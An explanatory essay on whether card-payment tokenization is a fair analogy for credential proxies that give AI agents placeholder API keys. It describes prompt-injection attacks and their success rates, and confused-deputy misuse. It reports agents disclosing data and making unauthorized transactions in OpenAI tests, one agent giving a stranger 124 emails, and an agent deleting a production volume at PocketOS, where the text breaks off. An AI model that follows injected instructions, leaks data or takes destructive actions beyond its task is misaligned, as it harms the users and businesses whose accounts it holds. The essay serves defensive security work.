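# Limits of the payment tokenization analogy for AI agent credentials

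## Card tokens, agent placeholders and the comparison between them

Payment tokenization replaces a card number with a stand-in value, which a shop or phone holds and which is of little use to a thief who copies it. The card networks published a common technical standard for this in 2014, and payments from phone wallets such as Apple Pay use that standard. Software engineers have since applied the same idea to the keys that let one program use another company's online service. In several products for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools and services), the agent holds a dummy value, and a separate program puts the real key into each outgoing request.

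Card tokens have worked well, but card payments also depend on banks that screen each charge and on rules about disputes and losses. Some of the engineers behind the technique of giving agents dummy keys named it after card tokenization, a name that suggests it should work well too. The comparison supports this only to the extent that agents have similar screening and rules.

### An online card payment, with and without a token

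In the standard account of card payments, which Visa's *A deep dive on tokens* (2024) follows, each payment involves four parties. The cardholder pays and the merchant sells. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and it approves or declines each charge. The acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer, and a payment gateway often relays messages between the merchant and the acquirer.

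A customer buys boots for $120 from an online shop and types in the card number, a string of 15 to 19 digits that identifies the issuer and the account. The shop sends the number and the price to its acquirer, which passes them through the card network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route. By then every party on the route has handled the number, and the shop may keep a copy so that the customer doesn't have to type it again. Someone who copies the number at any point on the route can try to spend with it elsewhere, and the patent text *Network token system* gives this exposure as the reason for inventing tokens.

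A payment token is a stand-in for a card number that works for payment only within set limits. It may be restricted to a particular merchant or device. The tokens in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* have a maximum amount and an expiry date. The tokenization standard comes from EMVCo, which six card networks jointly own. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024) describes the card number as the part of a transaction most valuable to a fraudster, and the token as a way to remove it from the transaction.

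The shop first has to obtain a token. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) describes how a shop saves a customer's card. The customer types the number once. The shop sends it to a token service provider instead of storing it. The provider issues tokens and records which card number each one belongs to. (In the United States, only the card networks did this at first, but other companies have since joined them.) The provider asks the card's issuer to verify the cardholder. If the issuer is satisfied, the provider sends the shop a token to store. The customer sees the last four digits of the real card number and may never learn that a token exists.

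When the same customer returns to buy a second pair, the payment follows these steps. *How Token Processing Works*, by Paymentology, a company that processes cards for issuers, describes the steps on the network's side.

1. The customer picks the saved card. The shop fetches the token and sends it to the acquirer with the price.
2. The acquirer passes the token to the card network.
3. The network looks the token up in its vault, finds the card number, and checks that this use of the token is a rightful one.
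4. The network sends the issuer both the card number and the token.
5. The issuer approves or declines.
6. The network takes the card number out of the answer, puts the token back in, and returns the answer to the acquirer and the shop.

The token turns back into a card number at step 3, inside the network, one hop before the bank that issued the card. Neither the shop nor the acquirer handles the card number during the purchase. Many token payments also carry a cryptogram, a code valid for only one transaction, so a thief who intercepts the whole message cannot send it again. EMVCo treats the cryptogram as optional when a shop uses a token it requested itself, and as part of the flow when a third party obtained the token for the shop.

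An older kind of card token differs from the network tokens of the EMVCo standard in a way that matters for the comparison with agents. Pandy and Crowe (2018), in *Industry Perspectives on the Evolution of EMV Payment Tokenization*, call it security tokenization or acquirer tokenization. The acquirer, or a technology company, gives the merchant a random string to keep in its database in place of the card number. This protects the database but does less to protect the payment, because, as Cybersource's *Network Tokenization Overview* explains, the token turns back into the card number during authorization. The real number then travels the ordinary route, whereas a network token stays in place from the merchant to the network.

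### An API call through a credential proxy

An API is an interface through which one program requests data or an action from another. An API credential is a key or token that lets any software that holds it call an online service. The most common form is the bearer token, a string that the service accepts from anyone who presents it. The shared word "token" is confusing because a bearer token is itself the secret, whereas a payment token stands in for one.

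Some services use request signatures instead of bearer tokens. The program signs each request with a secret key, which is never sent. A bearer token has to be included in the request, so some piece of software must have access to it.

Giving an AI agent a credential is risky because of prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that lets models run commands, warns developers that anything a model fetches over the network may contain such instructions. Developers have commonly passed credentials to programs in environment variables, named values that a program can read when it runs, and an agent with a command line can read them too. In an example from a ZenML tutorial, the agent reads the variable that holds a token for an internal wiki and puts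 the token in a web address, and the credential ends up in a stranger's access log without causing a crash or setting off an alarm. An early design of Anthropic's hosted agents had this weakness because code written by its model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment."

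The remedy has two parts. The placeholder is a dummy value that the agent holds instead of the real API credential. The credential proxy is a service between the agent and the API that replaces the placeholder with the real credential. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the manual for one such tool, describes the mechanism in enough detail to follow a single call. Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to look up charges through the API of Stripe, a payment company.

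1. Before starting the agent, the developer marks the Stripe key as a secret for one destination, api.stripe.com. The agent starts with a placeholder where the key would be: the prefix of a Stripe test key and then a row of zeros. The look of it matters, since Stripe's own client library rejects keys in the wrong format before sending anything.
2. The agent writes an ordinary request to api.stripe.com with the placeholder in it. Settings that the agent inherited at launch route the request to the proxy on the same machine.
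3. The proxy opens the encrypted request, which it can do because the agent's process accepts the proxy's own certificate. It compares the destination with the developer's rule and verifies, from the certificate of the server at the far end, that the server really belongs to Stripe.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, on that connection only, and sends the request on.
5. Stripe's server receives a request with a valid key, carries it out and replies.
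6. The proxy searches the reply for the real key, puts the placeholder back wherever it finds one, records the request in a log and hands the reply to the agent.

If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, the proxy leaves it unchanged, and the recipient gets a row of zeros. The search in step 6 is weaker than the rest because it catches only exact copies of the key in uncompressed text of up to two megabytes. Varlock tells users to bind a secret only to services they trust not to send it back.

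### Fly.io's Tokenizer

Proxies that add credentials to other programs' requests are an old device. The explicit comparison with card tokens goes back at least to Ben Toews's *Tokenized Tokens* (2023), a post on the blog of Fly.io, which runs its customers' applications on its own servers. The post is about Fly.io's own web application, built with the Ruby on Rails framework, and not about AI agents. The application had accumulated more and more secrets as it grew, and Fly.io worried that a serious flaw in Rails would give an attacker all of them.

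Toews considers three existing remedies and finds each inadequate for this case. A company can encrypt the secrets in the application's database, but the application then holds the means to decrypt them. It can move them to a secrets manager, a separate system that stores secrets and controls who may read them. But the application must still read bearer tokens into its memory to use them, and an attacker who has broken in can read them there too. Finally, the company can write a small separate service for each outside company it deals with. This works, but Fly.io dealt with many outside companies and would have needed many such services.

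The fourth way was a single proxy for all of them, which Fly.io called Tokenizer. Tokenizer holds a private key, and Fly.io encrypts each new secret it receives from an outside company with the matching public key. The web application can store the encrypted secret and pass it around but cannot read it. To make a call, the application sends a web request through Tokenizer and attaches the encrypted secret in an extra header, with instructions on where to put it. Tokenizer decrypts the secret, writes it into the request and forwards the request. An attacker who controlled the application could still have used Tokenizer to send a decrypted secret to the attacker's own server, so Fly.io added a list of permitted hosts for each secret.

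Toews says Tokenizer got its name because the approach is "pretty similar to how payment processors tokenize payment card information". The one technical difference is that a card network's token is an arbitrary number that the network has to look up in a vault, while Tokenizer needs no vault because its stand-in is the secret itself in encrypted form. This difference matters little for Toews's purpose, since a thief who copies only the stand-in learns nothing from it.

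### From web applications to agents

By early 2026, some products for agents used the same arrangement. Deno, a company that makes tools for running JavaScript, announced a sandbox (a closed-off virtual machine) for code written by language models. Its customers were building platforms that ran such code immediately, with real credentials and without human review. Under the heading "Secrets That Can't Be Stolen," Deno describes a feature that gives the code a long placeholder, while the real key appears only in requests to hosts the developer has approved.

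Fly.io built Tokenizer to guard against break-ins to a web application, but one of its customers wanted to use it with an AI agent. In a post about Deno's design, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he had learned from a Hacker News comment that Tokenizer implemented the same pattern. The customer quoted him in *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a thread on Fly.io's forum. The customer was running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a Fly.io sandbox, and the agent needed to push code to GitHub and call other services. The customer wanted Tokenizer to sit between the sandbox and those services so that the sandbox held no secrets.

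Most of the other products differ from this only in detail:

- OpenAI shows the model a name such as $API_KEY, and a helper process applies the real value for approved destinations.
- Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a sandbox in which the agent sees only a marker such as "proxy-managed". A proxy on the developer's own machine overwrites the login header of each matching request.
- Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced in April a version in which the sandboxed program sends a plain request and code outside the sandbox attaches the credential.
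- Anthropic keeps login tokens for outside tools in a vault. Claude calls those tools through a proxy, which receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call itself.

Anthropic treats Git separately. It uses the access token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts and builds the token into the connection, so the agent can push and pull without handling the token.

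The names vary as well. Varlock calls the pattern a credential broker. The security company hoop.dev uses the card industry's word outright, in hoop.dev's *How to Apply Tokenization to AI Agents*. Whether or not a given company had Fly.io's post in mind, the parts line up with those of a card payment:

| | Card payment with a network token | Agent's API call through a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Real secret | Card number | API credential |
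| Stand-in | Payment token | Placeholder |
| Holder of the stand-in | Merchant or phone | AI agent |
| Where the real secret returns | Card network, one hop before the issuer | Credential proxy, before the request reaches the service |
| What the last party receives | Card number and token | API credential only |

The match is loosest in the last two rows. An issuer receives the token along with the card number, so it can tell that the charge was made with a token. In the example above, Stripe's server receives a normal key, which doesn't show that an agent wrote the request. In this respect the placeholder is closer to the older acquirer token, which is also replaced by the real value early and mainly protects the party that stores it. Toews's phrase about payment processors also fits the acquirer token better.

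### The comparison as an argument

Vendors mostly claim less than the comparison suggests. OpenAI says only that its feature reduces the risk of leaks. Deno's documentation goes further and promises that developers can "run arbitrary code while keeping organization data and infrastructure safe", though it credits isolation and limits on outgoing traffic for this as well as the swapping of secrets. The thought that a reader is likely to take away from the card comparison is simpler and stronger than either statement. Written out, it goes like this:

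1. Payment tokens made stored card details safe to spread among many merchants and devices.
2. Placeholders do the same for API credentials among agents.
3. So an agent that holds only a placeholder is safe to deploy.

The first premise has decent support. When a customer loses a phone, the provider can delete the token on it and issue another for the new phone, and the card itself stays valid. Visa reports that online payments with tokens show on average 30 percent less fraud than payments with card numbers. Visa runs a token service, and the figure is observational, so some of the gap may reflect which merchants adopted tokens. Even by this figure, fraud with tokens is far from zero. The mechanism itself supports the second premise, as in the Stripe example.

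The conclusion is about something else, however. Both premises concern copies of a secret and what a thief can do with them. The conclusion concerns a piece of software that can use the secret all day through the proxy, and whether it is wise to let it. To get from the one to the other, the argument needs further premises that the comparison leaves unsaid. Two of them, reversal and the allocation of losses, are backstops, meaning arrangements that limit, reverse or pay for harm once someone has misused a credential. There are at least five in all:

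- The permission is narrow. Even in normal use the stand-in opens only a small scope, where scope means the set of actions and resources that a credential permits.
- Someone screens each use. A party other than the holder looks at the request before it takes effect and can refuse it, as an issuer can decline a charge.
- Someone can reverse a bad use afterwards. For cards the main instrument is the chargeback, the forced return of a disputed card payment, usually at the merchant's expense.
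- Rules allocate the loss. When money or data has gone for good, the parties know from rules or contracts who pays.
- The holder is trustworthy. Whoever properly holds the stand-in uses it as its owner wishes: the shop charges $120 for the boots, and the agent looks up the charges that the developer asked about.

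## Stealing a credential and misusing it through its holder

An attacker can do harm with an API credential in two ways. The first is theft, where the attacker obtains the secret and uses it from another machine. The second is misuse through the holder, where the attacker never obtains the secret but gets the software that properly holds it to make a harmful request.

The coding agent that looks up Stripe charges could have its key stolen or be tricked into misusing it. Suppose it reads a web page with hidden instructions. If they lead it to post its Stripe key to a stranger's website, the stranger can call Stripe's API next month, long after the developer has closed the agent. If they lead it to refund a charge that nobody had complained about, no outsider learns the key, but the money is still gone. Similarly, a thief may copy a card number, or a shop may charge a saved card for boots that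 the customer never ordered. A payment token addresses the copying, but the cardholder relies on the issuer and the chargeback to deal with the charge for the boots.

### How substitution stops theft

Theft is a practical worry for people who run agents. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One of them had twelve API keys in a start-up file for its command line, including a GitHub token. Another kept all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read. Maiti's remedy was a credential proxy in a separate container beside each agent. With a proxy in place, an attempt to steal the Stripe key goes roughly like this:

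1. Hidden instructions lead the agent to look for credentials. It searches its environment variables and files and finds the placeholder. The real key is in the proxy's memory, which the agent can't read.
2. The agent posts the placeholder to the attacker's website. No rule at the proxy allows the Stripe key to go there, so the proxy leaves the placeholder as it is or refuses the connection.
3. The attacker sends the placeholder to Stripe. This request doesn't pass through the developer's proxy, so nothing replaces the dummy value, and Stripe rejects it.

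The placeholder is useless to an outsider because only a program that can reach the proxy can use it. According to its manual, fnox, a proxy much like Varlock's, protects each session with a random password so that other users of a shared machine can't send requests with the developer's credentials. But programs running under the developer's own account can read that password. They can also bypass the proxy and fetch secrets with fnox's own command, and so can the agent, unless the developer confines it to a sandbox or a separate machine. Substitution therefore prevents theft only if something else keeps the agent away from where the real keys are stored.

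The proxy itself can also leak the key if it replaces the placeholder in every outgoing request, whatever the destination. Programmers test software with echo servers, public websites that send back whatever they receive. If the agent sends a request containing the placeholder to an echo server, the proxy inserts the real key, and the server returns the whole request, key included. The agent then has the real key, and the owner of the echo server has seen it too.

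A host allowlist blocks this attack by listing the servers permitted for each credential, as Fly.io's Tokenizer does. The echo server then receives only the placeholder and sends that back. This precaution is easy to overlook. In a March 2026 Hacker News discussion of such proxies, a developer called hardsnow described adding host rules, and lancetipton, who was building a similar system, replied that his replaced the placeholder in any request that contained one.

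A permitted server can also send a key back, for example in an error message, so fnox searches replies for it, as Varlock does. It also limits where in a request it can replace a placeholder with the real key. Each rule names one header or one URL parameter, and fnox never rewrites the request body. Without that limit, an agent could put its GitHub placeholder in a public comment, and the proxy would publish the real token on GitHub, which the allowlist permits.

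All of this concerns where the key may go, while a separate setting controls where the agent's other data may go. In fnox's default strict mode, the proxy refuses connections to any host the developer has not listed. In its permissive mode, traffic to unlisted hosts passes through uninspected, so the agent could send a list of Stripe customers anywhere even though the Stripe key stays safe. Maiti uses both kinds of control, with a separate network rule that blocks each agent from all but a few named destinations.

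### Corvic AI's tests of its own vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) at Corvic AI tested whether the company's working product, Security Vault, keeps credentials out of an agent's reach. Agents that use it don't hold even a placeholder. An agent's code names a connector, a stored record for one outside service, and the vault adds that service's credential to the request where the agent can't see it.

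On September 27, 2026, the team ran two experiments, with 16 probes in total, in the sandbox where the agents' code runs. The team fixed the expected result of each probe in advance. In the first experiment, the sandbox had a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The test code looked for secrets in 20 environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files, and two internal addresses from which programs on cloud machines can often fetch credentials. It found none. The second experiment used a connector for GitHub. The code requested the identity of the logged-in user without supplying a credential, and the request succeeded, so the vault must have added one.

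Both experiments also sent requests to services that should not receive the credential. Three echo services returned the requests with no credential in them. OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to either connector, rejected a request because it carried no login. The successful GitHub request makes these results meaningful, because a sandbox with no working network connection would also have leaked nothing.

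All 16 probes passed, but one connector didn't work. The vault put the FRED key in a header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked in the process. Kenney and colleagues scored functionality and security separately, and they take the failure as evidence that storing credentials centrally doesn't guarantee a correct setup for each service.

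This is decent evidence for the mechanism in one product, though the makers ran the tests themselves, in their own account and with two connectors. They didn't test redirects from one server to another, or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over. Nor did they try prompt injection on an agent that used the vault, which they call the most valuable next step. For the effect on injection and other threats they offer estimates instead:

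| Threat | Score without the vault | Score with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Agent finds a credential in its surroundings | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Credential leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector with too much permission | 20 | 15 |
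| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

Each score is a likelihood from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact from 1 to 5. Kenney and colleagues chose these numbers by judgment and describe them as ordinal, so they can rank the threats, but a fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean a fifth of the risk is left. The ranking is consistent with how a vault works. The threats whose scores fall most are ways for a secret to leak. The score for excessive permission hardly changes, because a token that can write to a database can still do so when it is kept in a vault. The score for prompt injection falls by about half, presumably because a hijacked agent can no longer reveal the key but can still use it.

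### The objection that the agent can still do everything

On March 12, 2026, guyb3 announced OneCLI, an open-source credential proxy for agents, on Hacker News (*Show HN*, 2026). guyb3 described the idea as giving agents "access without giving them secrets." A commenter, paxys, asked how that helped, since "the agent can still do exactly what it could have done" with the real key.

Two others answered that the agent could no longer leak a key, either to another service or in an email to an attacker. Paxys doubted that leaks were the main problem, pointing out that in the mishaps on OneCLI's own page, models had run unwanted operations on the right service. Paxys said that a placeholder does not prevent this and that users might feel safer than they were. A commenter called ipince connected this to prompt injection, arguing that if hidden instructions can get an agent to give away its keys,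 they can also get it to use its services for the attacker's benefit.

For a proxy that only swaps keys, paxys is right about everything the agent does through permitted services while it is running, but the objection leaves out what happens once the agent stops. Someone who steals a bearer token can use it from anywhere until it expires or its owner cancels it. Kenney and colleagues make this the last stage in their account of how a leak turns into damage, and they cite Meli and colleagues' finding that many secrets exposed in public code stayed valid long afterwards. After a theft, the developer has to notice the loss, cancel the key and replace it in every program that used it. By contrast, an attacker who works through the agent can no longer use the credential once the developer stops the agent or the proxy. That attacker's calls also pass through the proxy, which can log them.

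Misuse can still cause lasting harm, such as a deleted database. Some APIs also let a caller create new keys or invite new users, and an agent that does this for an attacker gives the attacker access that outlasts the session. A proxy that searches replies for the old key won't detect a new one.

The value of protecting a credential from theft also depends on how long the credential lasts. Another commenter, skywhopper, argued that people who fear leaks only because their keys are permanent should change the keys. If a token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most, so the proxy offers less of an advantage. However, many services still issue keys with no expiry date.

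Another reply to paxys is that a proxy can refuse some requests, since every call must pass through it. An fnox rule can, for example, confine a GitHub token to certain kinds of request on one repository. In a later post, OneCLI's developers describe their product as one of several layers that users need. They had added limits on how many requests an agent may send and planned to let a person approve requests before they go out. Such rules answer the objection only for the requests they block. The fnox manual describes its sandbox as limiting where credentials can go, "not what an allowed request says."

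### A merchant's server and an agent as holders

The complaint from paxys would also apply to merchants, since a shop that stores a token for a customer's card can send a charge the customer never agreed to. People accept this partly because of the kind of holder a merchant is.

A shop's payment code is fixed. It sends the token in the same way each time a customer presses the button, whatever the product reviews on the page contain. The shop's contract with its acquirer requires it to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, the card industry's rules for protecting card data. If the shop cheats or is careless, the acquirer knows whom to pursue and can stop handling its payments.

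Programmers set most of the steps of ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps as it goes, based on the task and the text it reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on agent security, draws this distinction and rates agents by how flexible they are in several respects, such as which outside data they read, who determines their sequence of steps, and whether they can change things or only look them up. More flexibility makes an agent more useful but also gives an attacker more ways in. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages, plans its own work and runs commands is highly flexible in all three respects.

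An attacker who breaks into a merchant's server usually needs a mistake in the code or a stolen password, and the merchant can fix the code or change the password. An agent is built to read text and act on it, so an attacker with no access to the machine can still try to manipulate the agent by leaving text where it will find it. The company that runs the agent can sign a contract much like a merchant's, with security duties and penalties, and this may make it more careful about which agents it deploys. But the company can't promise what the agent will do after reading the next email the way a shop can promise what its checkout code will do.

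### The confused deputy

Computer scientists called misuse through the holder the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler collected statistics in a directory named SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

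Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler wrote its output over the billing records. Nobody had stolen a password or broken any code. The part of the compiler that saves debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

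Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The operators had given it permission to write in SYSX for the statistics, and the customer had given it permission to write the output file. The compiler had no way to specify which permission it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because the customer had none.

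An agent behind a credential proxy is in much the same position as the compiler. The developer gives it authority over the Stripe account, but its instructions may come from a web page it has just read. The proxy receives a request from the right program, for the right host, with the right placeholder, and adds the key. Nothing in the request shows whose instructions the agent is following. Kenney and colleagues also see Hardy's problem in an agent that holds broad authority and accepts instructions from untrusted sources.

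Hardy's solution is harder to apply to AI agents than his diagnosis. It works for a compiler because fixed code, given a separate capability for each of the two files, will use each for its proper purpose. A language model receives the developer's request and the text of the web page as one stream of input, and Maiti, following a study of agents by Shapira and colleagues, argues that the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. An agent with one capability for reading charges and another for refunds could still use the second because of instructions on a web page. Removing the refund capability before the agent reads the page would prevent this, but somebody would have to know in advance that the task won't need refunds.

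### How often prompt injection succeeds

The danger of giving a credential to an agent that can be tricked depends on how often hidden instructions redirect it. That rate varies widely with the model, the kind of task and the attacker's effort, and it has changed a great deal within 2026.

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and it builds a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover harms such as sending out private data, deleting data and making unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a single attack on that model succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against the best model from another developer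 in that comparison, and 24 to 53 percent of the time against most of the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for Astra on nearly the same set of attacks, compared with 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both cards date from September. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have been easier to hijack than agents that write code, but they have quickly become harder to hijack. VentureBeat reported in February that single attempts succeeded 17.8 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 using a screen without extra safeguards, and that the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. In Anthropic's September test of screen use, which also allowed 200 attempts per scenario, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded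 against Fable 5.1.

A fixed set of attacks tends to understate a model's vulnerability, because a real attacker can change tactics. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Without extra safeguards, 57 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, including at least one in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With filters that inspect incoming text for injected instructions, the success rate fell to 13 percent, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios.

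Fable 5.1 comes with a filter that passes certain security-related requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came from the older model's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Developers who use the product are still exposed, because the older model's actions go through the same proxy with the same key. The test also deliberately favored the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they face and risk detection with repeated attempts.

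Low success rates can still matter because attacks take little effort to repeat. Anthropic gives the example of one email with hidden text sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarizes the mail. If each agent had a 0.1 percent chance of following the hidden instructions, about one would be expected to follow them. That agent would then act with the full permission of its owner's credential. This calculation is only an illustration, because the benchmark consists of attacks that Gray Swan had selected for their success, and ordinary spam would probably succeed less often.

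Agents can also misuse a credential with no attacker involved. OpenAI placed its models in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though each task could be done safely. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data it should have kept private in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests and carried out unauthorized transactions in 6.8 percent. With instructions on when to ask the user first, the transaction figure fell to 4.3 percent, while disclosures stayed about the same at 4.5 percent. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary office work should produce fewer. Still, a credential proxy would have forwarded such requests like any others.

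### A leak of email without a stolen key

The study by Shapira and colleagues that Maiti draws on contains a plain case of misuse. The researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory setting. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that gives each agent an owner, its own machine, and messaging and email accounts through which other people can also write to it. A person who was not the owner asked one agent for email records. The agent retrieved and disclosed 124 of them, some containing sensitive personal information.

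In Maiti's account, nobody needed to obtain the agent's email credential to cause the disclosure. The agent was entitled to read the mailbox, and its requests would have looked like any others it sent to the mail service. The agent's mistake was in deciding whom to serve. Maiti reports that the agents in the study tended to satisfy whoever spoke to them most urgently, recently or coercively.

The outcome would almost certainly have been the same if the agent had held only a placeholder. The mail service would have been on the allowlist, since reading mail was part of the agent's job, and the proxy would have put the real credential into each request. A rule against unknown destinations might not have helped either, because the requester had reached the agent through a channel the agent needed for its work, and the agent could send the records back the same way. Maiti notes that the same behavior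 with patient records would count as a reportable breach under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data.

Attackers can sometimes get data out through an address on the allowlist. VentureBeat describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Hidden instructions led the agent to send private files out through one of Anthropic's own web addresses, which the sandbox allowed while blocking most of the internet. Thousands of customers use that address, so checking only the host doesn't show whether a file is going to the user's account or someone else's.

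## How much a card token and an API credential permit

How much harm a tricked agent can do depends on what its credential permits. A payment token permits only requests to charge money, so misuse causes a financial loss with an upper limit. An API credential may let its holder read, send, publish and delete things, and no single limit covers all of these.

### The limits on a payment token

A shop that stores a token for a customer's card can use it only to request payments. It can't use the token to read the customer's bank statements or order a second card. If the shop overcharges, the loss is money, and it can't exceed the card's credit limit (or, with a debit card, roughly the account balance). Because these losses can be added together, a business that issues a thousand tokens, each limited to $120, can calculate before issuing any that it can lose at most $120,000 through them.

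An ordinary network token does not itself limit the amount of a charge. The boot shop could charge $900 to its saved token, and the issuer might approve it. Some newer tokens made for purchases by AI agents, such as Stripe's shared payment token, permit less. According to Stripe, the buyer first gives a payment method to the agent, the application that shops for the buyer. The agent asks Stripe for a token for one seller and one amount and sends it to that seller, who charges it through the seller's own Stripe account. The seller can look up the card's brand and last four digits but never gets the full number.

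If an agent were buying the $120 boots, it could fill in the fields that Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists as follows:

| Field | Required? | Value for the boots | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment_method | Yes | The customer's card | Sets which card pays |
| seller_details | Yes | The boot shop | Other sellers can't charge the token |
| currency | Yes | usd | Fixes the unit of the limit |
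| max_amount | Yes | 12000 (in cents) | The shop can't take more than $120 |
| expires_at | No | This time tomorrow | The shop can't start a payment later |
| setup_future_usage | No | Left empty | If filled in, lets the shop keep the card for later purchases with the customer present |

A Stripe shared payment token must have a maximum amount, but an expiry date is optional. Stripe's sample token allows up to $10 and expires 24 hours after its creation. Stripe keeps a running total of what the seller has taken. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, the token stops working when that total reaches the limit, when the token expires, when the seller marks it as resolved, or when the party that issued it revokes it.

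Adyen, another payment company, sets tighter rules for a similar token. Its *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* requires an expiry date and ties each token to one checkout session as well as one merchant. If the customer abandons the checkout and starts again, the agent needs a new token.

### Harms with no common unit

The coding agent in the earlier example had a Stripe key to look up charges. An unrestricted Stripe key can also issue refunds, change customer records and cancel subscriptions. A GitHub token may let its holder read private code, publish it, delete a repository or give a stranger access. The harm from publishing files and the harm from deleting a repository have no common unit, so the token's owner can't set the equivalent of a $5,000 credit limit.

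Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose an agent that starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time by drawing on a budget that refills. The amount drawn depends on the permission's weight, and they suggest weights of 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer (change settings or other people's access). They acknowledge that the resulting amount is "not an objective measure of how privileged an action is" and doesn't estimate the likely loss. An administrator has to choose the weights. The proposal is still a design, and how well it works in practice is not yet known.

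Unlike sums of money, permissions can also do more harm together than the total of what each could do alone. Two tokens worth $100 each can cost their owner $200. But permission to read private files and permission to post in public may each do little harm alone, while an agent that has both can publish the files. If the agent also reads text from strangers, that text may contain instructions to publish them. Parkinson and colleagues account for this danger by multiplying their prices by 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of three properties that the agent has acquired in its current session: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send or change things. With one property the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request.

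### How scopes work

API providers limit credentials through scopes. Many use OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens on which a user lets one program act on an account held with another company. It works like this:

1. The program asks for one or more scopes by name, such as permission to read a calendar.
2. The provider shows the user the request, and the user agrees or refuses.
3. The provider issues an access token with the agreed scopes.
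4. At each call, the API checks whether those scopes cover the requested operation, and refuses the call if they don't.

When developers create a key by hand, they choose its permissions on the provider's website, if the provider offers a choice. The check at each call is the same.

A developer can use scopes to limit an API credential only as finely as the provider has defined them. Akamai's *Delete a volume* shows that the scope for reading and changing volumes (virtual disks) on the company's cloud service also permits deleting them permanently. A developer can't use that scope to let an agent create volumes without also letting it delete them.

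GitHub's older "classic" tokens have a scope called repo that covers every repository the user can reach. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding agent that uses a token with this scope to connect to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in all the user's repositories.

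An incident in 2025 showed why such broad access is dangerous. Someone hid instructions in an issue on a public repository, and an agent that read the issue copied material from private repositories into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) names the single broad token as the root cause. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token with read access to only the public repository would have prevented the leak. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens allow this restriction.

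### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. It kept its database on Railway, a company that hosts customers' applications. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of that database to April 24, 2026, a Friday. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave this account the next day:

1. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
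2. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume on Railway.
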